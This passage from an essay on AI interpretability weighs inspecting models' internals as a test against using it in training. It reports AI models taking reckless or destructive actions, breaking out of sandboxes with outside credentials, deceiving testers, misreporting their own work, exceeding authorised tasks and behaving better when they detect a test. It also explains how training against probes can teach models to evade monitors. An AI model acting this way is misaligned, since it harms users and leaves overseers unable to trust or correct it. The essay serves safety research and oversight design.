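| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, any data they could make | 4.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% |
| The first option, plus imitation of a frozen copy's word probabilities | 18.7% |
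| Any method, including steering | 26.4% |

Steering may account for much of the difference between 18.7 and 26.4 per cent, but the unrestricted agents could also use reinforcement learning and other methods. Each figure comes from a single run on one small model. The experiment compared results only on the tests the agents were trying to improve on, so it doesn't show whether steering had fewer side effects than the alternatives.

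In an early trial on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. It could write training data but not choose a new training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. These scores cover only the same ten faults, and the unfinished version had already had some alignment training. Even so, developers can apparently correct a good deal of known misbehaviour without finding its cause inside the model.

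The word "well-characterized" in the title is an important limit, because the agents need a benchmark to work on, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that rare or unknown faults don't have one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that when results are hard to judge, automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, which would leave developers confident in a misaligned model. Inspection might be most valuable for faults of this kind, but these repair experiments could not test that because they began with faults that behavioural tests had already found.

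### Repairs with and without a confirmed diagnosis

*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes the comparison with medicine further and describes a "health check" for models. The system treats wrong answers on benchmarks rather than misalignment. An AI agent looks for patterns in the errors, using the model's behaviour and sometimes its internal signals. It then writes down a hypothesis about the cause, with a statistical test that it may not change afterwards. If the test supports the hypothesis, the agent looks for a repair, starting with the least invasive kind: a new prompt, then a procedure with several steps, then a change to the model's internals, and finally retraining, which needs human approval.

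The system then compares the repaired model with the original on questions it did not use to choose the repair. Liu and colleagues describe three cases in detail.

| Task and model | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts, Gemma | 49.2% | 79.7% | 45 | 6 |
| Sorting words, Nemotron | 12.0% | 25.6% | 22 | 5 |
| Understanding audio, Gemma | 43.0% | 60.2% | 30 | 8 |

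The last column shows a side effect that an average score would not show. The percentages imply that Nemotron originally sorted 15 of 125 lists correctly, so it lost a third of those correct answers even though its total number of correct answers more than doubled.

None of the three repairs changed the weights or activations. For word sorting, the repair was a prompt telling the model to copy the words exactly. The strongest evidence for the diagnosis behind this repair was that the model's answers changed when the agent reworded a question without changing its meaning, which anyone can observe without looking inside the model. For the audio task, the system found a repair even though its tests refuted one explanation and left two others undecided, so Liu and colleagues don't claim to know why that repair worked.

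Across text, images and audio, repairs raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 percentage points. It is not yet known how much the diagnoses contributed to this, because Liu and colleagues left to future work a comparison with an agent given the same time and computing power to search for repairs directly. They also made at most one repair for each model and task, so they did not test whether a second round would preserve the first improvement.

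### Inspection before a release

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. Anthropic's cards from 2026 show that it regularly inspects its models' internals, mainly to help interpret behaviour that other tests have revealed.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that it was doing something wrong. This finding could affect how developers correct the behaviour. A model that doesn't recognise a forbidden action may need more examples of what is forbidden, whereas one that recognises it and goes ahead needs training that changes how it acts on that knowledge. But "aware" is an interpretation of the activations, and a feature for wrongdoing could be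 active simply because wrongdoing is relevant to the task.

Anthropic has also used inspection to improve its behavioural tests. A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user. All Things How reports that Claude Opus 4.7 became more deceptive when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of this awareness. Deception increased more than it had in earlier models, and Anthropic had not fully resolved the question when it released the model.

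This is probably the clearest case in which looking inside a commercial model revealed something that ordinary tests missed. It suggests that those tests made the model look more honest than it was. This conclusion depends on the suppression having no other effect on the model, which researchers can check by suppressing unrelated features to the same degree. The case is less impressive as a decision about treatment, since the finding did not prevent the release.

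The problem has since become more pressing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain a model. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Its outputs also mentioned suspecting a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model. The training may have made the model much safer, or it may have made it better at detecting tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

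*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a June 2026 critique, argues that Anthropic underestimates how often its models recognise tests. It also objects that many of the AI systems judging the models come from the same family, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) places these findings within a broader argument that severe and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. The company bases this argument on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If Anthropic could reliably detect most problems by inspection, it would have less need for the other arguments.

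Anthropic has changed its judgement of risk mainly in response to its models' behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept that rating three weeks later. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk for Mythos 5.2 is still low, but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", without saying what result would have led to a different rating.

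### The model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a finding can be useful without a diagnosis of its cause. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved the release in September. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests, sometimes inaccurately described what it had done, and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without asking.

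The published accounts describe what the model did in tests, and none of them mentions finding the problem by inspecting the model's internals. OpenAI could withhold the model without knowing which features were responsible. It needed a standard for release, a test showing that the model fell short of it, and the willingness to give up a planned product.

The fault may have been partly a side effect of making the model more persistent. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks could plausibly make it less likely to stop and ask for permission.

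OpenAI plans to keep the underlying base model and give it more reinforcement learning, Asianet Newsable reports. This is closer to Amodei's idea of treating a faulty model than to Olah's idea of discarding it. But the treatment is broad, and OpenAI will have to make sure the new training reduces the deception instead of teaching the model to conceal it from the same tests.

Anthropic also delayed a model in 2026, but as a precaution. In November it postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve its security and its alignment standards, and that no incident or specific concern had prompted the decision.

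### Progress towards the 2027 goal

As of the end of 2026, the published evidence doesn't show that Anthropic can reliably detect most model problems by inspection, which was Amodei's goal for 2027. In August 2025 Potts, who is enthusiastic about interpretability, wrote that he still had no AI safety success story for it. He said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural tests in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

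Inspection has made progress since then. The experiment on Opus 4.7 gave Anthropic information that its ordinary tests had not, and the toxic persona feature shows how a reading might reveal a fault early. But these are individual findings about faults that researchers were already looking for. They don't show what share of a model's problems inspection would detect, or how often it would flag a sound model as faulty. Help Net Security reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was still using interpretability alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

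Anthropic could measure its progress directly. Before each release, a team with access only to the model's internals could list every problem it expected the model to have. A year later, the company could compare this list with the problems that testers and users had found. The share of those problems that the team had predicted would show how close inspection had come to detecting "most" of them, and the predictions that never came true would give some idea of how many false alarms it had raised.

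## Using inspection results to train the model

A team that finds a fault by inspecting a model will want to use the finding to fix the model. Amodei's cycle of scan, drug and second scan serves this purpose, but he warned in a footnote that training a model on the results of a scan can make later scans less reliable.

### Interpretability as a test set

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they hold back to measure its performance. If test questions get into the training data, a high score no longer shows that the model can handle new questions.

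In his footnote, Amodei proposes that interpretability should serve as the test set for alignment, with methods that reward good behaviour as the training set. Those methods may teach a model to appear aligned without being so, and inspection is an independent check only if nobody has trained the model to pass it. Developers should therefore be very hesitant to train a production model directly on features or circuits. They should also avoid inspecting the model too often during a training run, because each change they make in response carries some information about the inspection into the training.

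The scan loses its independence much faster when developers train against it directly than when they learn only whether a model passed. If they add a feature's activity to the loss, they can calculate at every step how to adjust each weight to reduce that activity, whereas a pass-or-fail result gives them at most one bit of information.

Even a few scan results can mislead developers. Suppose a training method always produces a faulty model, and the scan misses 10 per cent of faulty models. The developers adjust the method each time a model fails the scan and try again, but no adjustment helps. If the scan's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If one passed, the developers would probably conclude that their last adjustment had worked.

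Amodei limits his warning to official, high-stakes models, so researchers remain free to experiment on others. He doesn't specify how many scans are too many.

### Discarding or correcting a flagged model

How developers use a scan can matter a great deal. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 models are faulty, and that a scan flags 90 per cent of the faulty models and 10 per cent of the sound ones. It flags 18 faulty models and 8 sound ones. The other 74 pass, including 2 faulty models.

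The developers could discard the 26 flagged models, as in the second chance Olah described, or correct each one until it passes. Suppose 70 per cent of the corrections to faulty models remove the fault, while the other 30 per cent remove only the sign that the scan detects. On average, 5.4 of the 18 flagged faulty models would then remain faulty, in addition to the 2 that the scan missed.

| Illustration | Discard flagged models | Correct them until they pass |
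|---|---|---|
| Models that pass | 74 | 100 |
| Faulty models among them | 2 | 7.4 |
| Share that are faulty | 2.7% | 7.4% |

All 100 models now pass the scan, so repeating it won't reveal the 7.4 that are faulty. The corrected models are the riskiest, because about 21 per cent of them (5.4 of 26) are faulty, slightly more than the 20 per cent of all models that were faulty before the scan.

Correction is still much better than releasing all 100 models untreated, and it saves the 8 sound models that the developers would otherwise have discarded. But it does as well as discarding, which leaves 2.7 per cent of released models unsound, only if no more than about 4 per cent of corrections remove the sign without fixing the fault.

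Nobody knows the real figure for capable models, and it probably depends on the training method. Training the model to lower the scan's reading specifically favours removing the sign, while fine-tuning it on good examples without using the scan does not.

### Drugs that suppressed a warning sign

In the 1980s, cardiologists learned that treating a warning sign can go badly wrong. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Patients with many extra beats were also more likely to die, so doctors expected that suppressing the beats with drugs would save lives.

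The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, it enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned only the patients who had responded to receive either that drug or a placebo. Every patient given the drug after randomization had therefore already had the equivalent of a clean second scan.

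NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the rate of the deaths they were meant to prevent. Non-fatal problems were about equally common in the two groups, so they would not have warned doctors of the danger. The researchers could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

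The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the researchers tried to enrol patients at greater risk of serious rhythm problems, who presumably had more to gain. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, they stopped this part early too, because more patients died on the drug even though it suppressed their extra beats.

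The outcome in CAST was in one way worse than in the example of the 100 models, where an unsuccessful correction only left the fault in place. The drugs in CAST removed the sign but added a new danger. A developer who checked a correction only by repeating the scan would miss both a remaining fault and a new danger.

The trial doesn't discredit every warning sign, or even every use of these drugs. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending the trial's result to heart conditions the researchers never studied.

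### How a marker earns trust

Extra heartbeats served as a surrogate endpoint, which the FDA defines as a substitute, in a clinical trial, for directly measuring how a patient feels, functions or survives. A scan can also be a surrogate endpoint, because the legal definition quoted in the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists radiographic images among the possible markers.

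Slides from ISCTM, a society for clinical-trial methods, set out the three levels of trust that American regulators use:

| Level | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Not yet sufficient | Further study |
| Reasonably likely | Good reasons to expect a benefit, but too little clinical data | Accelerated approval, followed by a trial that checks the benefit |
| Validated | Known to predict a benefit, with a clear explanation | Ordinary approval |

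The amyloid drugs that won accelerated approval did so at the middle level.

A marker needs more than a correlation with the outcome to reach the top level. The National Academies' *Surrogate Markers and Endpoints* (2023) adds that the change in the marker must "explain" the change in the outcome. Extra heartbeats were correlated with death, but reducing them did not reduce deaths. ISCTM warns that a treatment may also affect patients by a route unrelated to the disease, and a marker can't detect harm caused that way.

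Validating a marker usually requires data from several trials, as AgencyIQ's *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* explains. Researchers compare each drug's effect on the marker with its effect on patients. If the drugs that improve the marker most also help patients most, the marker is a reasonable guide to new drugs that work in a similar way. Regulators accept blood pressure, for example, as a marker.

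AI researchers could validate an internal reading by the same method, with different ways of correcting a model in place of drugs. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Treatment for deception | Fall in the internal sign | Fall in deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on honest answers | 30% | 25% |
| A new system prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Rewards for honest behaviour | 70% | 60% |
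| Training to reduce the sign itself | 95% | 10% |

In this illustration, the sign is a good guide to how well treatments work, except for the one that targets the sign, where it is very poor. Researchers would miss this if they validated the sign only on the other treatments, so they need to include the treatment they plan to use.

Trying many treatments shouldn't be the main obstacle, since AI agents can already do that in a single project. Filling in the last column is harder, because somebody has to recognise the deceptive answers without relying on the scan. People can do this for planted faults and for lies they can check, but it is much harder for hidden faults.

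### When the model can adapt to the examination

Unlike a tumour or a software bug, a capable model may recognise that it is being examined, since its training data can include descriptions of safety tests and interpretability. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently recognised some of its tests. It is less clear whether a model could deliberately disguise its activations from a scan.

A sign of a fault can also disappear without any intention to hide it. Bacteria develop resistance to an antibiotic because the drug kills those that are not resistant. Training similarly favours changes to the weights that reduce the loss, and removing only the sign may reduce it as much as removing the fault. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) cites studies in which training against a detector led models to evade it while the unwanted behaviour continued.

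The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Critics of Goodfire's research made the same objection in the forum discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, arguing that training on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

### Goodfire's case for using internal readings

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from February 2026, argues that developers should use interpretability to guide training. At present they train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again, hoping that the tests catch everything they care about. Goodfire compares this to steering a bus by looking in a fogged-up rear-view mirror. (The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that Goodfire announced this line of research along with a $150 million fundraising round, at a valuation of $1.25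 billion.)

In the essay's example, a model trained on solved mathematics problems written in the style of a pirate gets better at mathematics but also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the proposed change to the model into parts associated with different features, some for mathematics and some for pirate speech. Developers could then accept the mathematics parts and reject the others. This might have helped with the model that became malicious after training on insecure code, since its developers could have kept what it learned about programming and blocked the change in character.

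Blocking the pirate features doesn't work, because the model is still trained to reproduce the pirate text and learns another way to do it. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't "fight" backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change each weight. Goodfire hopes to make the intended lesson the easiest one to learn. If becoming honest reduces a model's loss and is easier than evading the detector, training should tend to make the model honest.

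Another argument for using internal readings in training doesn't depend on Goodfire's methods. Ratings of a model's answers are surrogates too, and a model can learn to satisfy them without being aligned. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) argues that this superficial compliance could be harder if training also used information from the model's internals. If so, keeping inspection out of training protects the final test but makes the model more likely to be misaligned when it is tested.

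*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* falls between the two camps, rejecting the straightforward version of the idea for language models but supporting research into other designs. Its example is human compassion. People can feel distress because they believe a distant friend is suffering, without seeing or hearing the friend. The brain's reward system therefore seems to respond to the content of a belief, roughly as an AI model's training would if it used readings of the model's internals.

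### Fewer false claims from Gemma

Goodfire's main evidence concerns hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect such claims from the activations of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. When a probe flagged a claim, the model could keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the quality of the retraction or correction, and the researchers used these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

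The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. The reduction had three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 13 points came from retractions and corrections of particular claims.
- 35 points came from the effect of inserting these into the answer, which made the model more accurate in what it wrote next.

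Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes while the model answers. The untrained model, with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted, already reduced hallucinations by roughly 30 per cent. The probes caught only 56 per cent of hallucinations, though about 85 per cent of the claims they flagged were indeed false.

Prasad and colleagues protected the reward from tampering by having the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model while it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore improve its score only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its own activations. After training, the reward probes still worked about as well on the trained model as on the original.

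This is encouraging, but hallucinations are a favourable case because a grader with web search can check whether a claim is true, so the researchers could judge the result without relying on the probes. But they used the same commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label the probes' training data and to grade the final answers, so any consistent mistake it made would affect both. They also consider it plausible that further training would teach the model to evade the probes.

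The method's low cost is a strong argument for it. Computing rewards with the probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

### More honest answers with updated probes

Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen went further in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, because their probes read the model they were training. Each probe turns the activations h into a score:

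z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

A positive score z means the probe detects dishonesty. The training adds a penalty of max(0, 1 + z), which is zero only if the score is −1 or lower. A second penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests. After every change to the model, the researchers updated the probes on a fixed collection of labelled examples, so the probes kept up with changes in the activations. Probes left unchanged were much less effective.

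The honesty test used 100 prompts that pressured a model to contradict what it had said it believed. After training, the honesty score of one model, Qwen3-14B, rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type and number of probes. In one case, a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had never existed. The original model wrote it, while the trained model objected that the dinosaur was real.

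The researchers then trained new probes from scratch to see whether they could still detect dishonesty. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the new probes scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 on the original model. This answers one serious worry about updating probes, that a model trained against one probe after another might stop representing dishonesty in any readable way. But the main check used labelled examples similar to those in the training, and a probe that recognises such examples may still miss a lie the model tells on its own initiative.

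The same method reduced harmful answers in two other models, with odd side effects. The trained models almost never openly refused a harmful request. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Other answers were garbled. The probes penalised signs of harmfulness but did not specify what a good answer would look like.

On one of these models, probes gave better results than ordinary training on pairs of good and bad answers when examples were scarce. With 5,000 pairs, the two methods did about equally well. The advantage of inspecting a model's internals may therefore be greatest for faults that developers have few examples of.

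### Keeping some detectors in reserve

Goodfire accepts that using interpretability in training conflicts with using it as a test, and suggests using different tools for each. Training tools have to run constantly, so they need to use little compute. The final test happens only once, so it can use slow tools that need more compute, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model.

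In the example of the 100 models, suppose the developers have a reserved scan that is as accurate as the first and whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. It would catch about 6.7 of the 7.4 faulty models that remain after correction. About 84 models would pass the reserved scan, and about 0.9 per cent of them would be faulty. But if the corrections had also removed the sign that the reserved scan detects, it would catch far fewer faulty models.

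It is hard to judge in advance whether two tools are different enough. Goodfire acknowledges that its most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so they might all fail on a model that violates it.

Wehner and Fritz tested a simple version of the idea on Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters. They trained several probes to detect toxic language, used some of them to choose which answers the model should learn from, and kept two other probes out of the training. For comparison, they also trained the model with an ordinary classifier that read only the text. Before training, 23 per cent of the model's answers were toxic.

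| What guided the training | Toxic answers afterwards | Accuracy of reserved probes | Accuracy of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Surprisingly, the reserved probes lost the most accuracy when the training had not used probes at all. If that holds more generally, developers can't keep a detector reliable just by leaving it out of training, because ordinary training also changes the activations it reads. They would have to recheck it after every round of training. The result is only suggestive, since Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once on a very small model and describe their results as noisy.

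Goodfire calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and wants them tested extensively before anyone uses them on a leading model. Even a working detector reserved for the final test would be fully independent only until developers acted on its result. If they retrain a failing model until it passes, they can no longer rely on that detector as an independent test, and they must either find another or be willing to discard the model.
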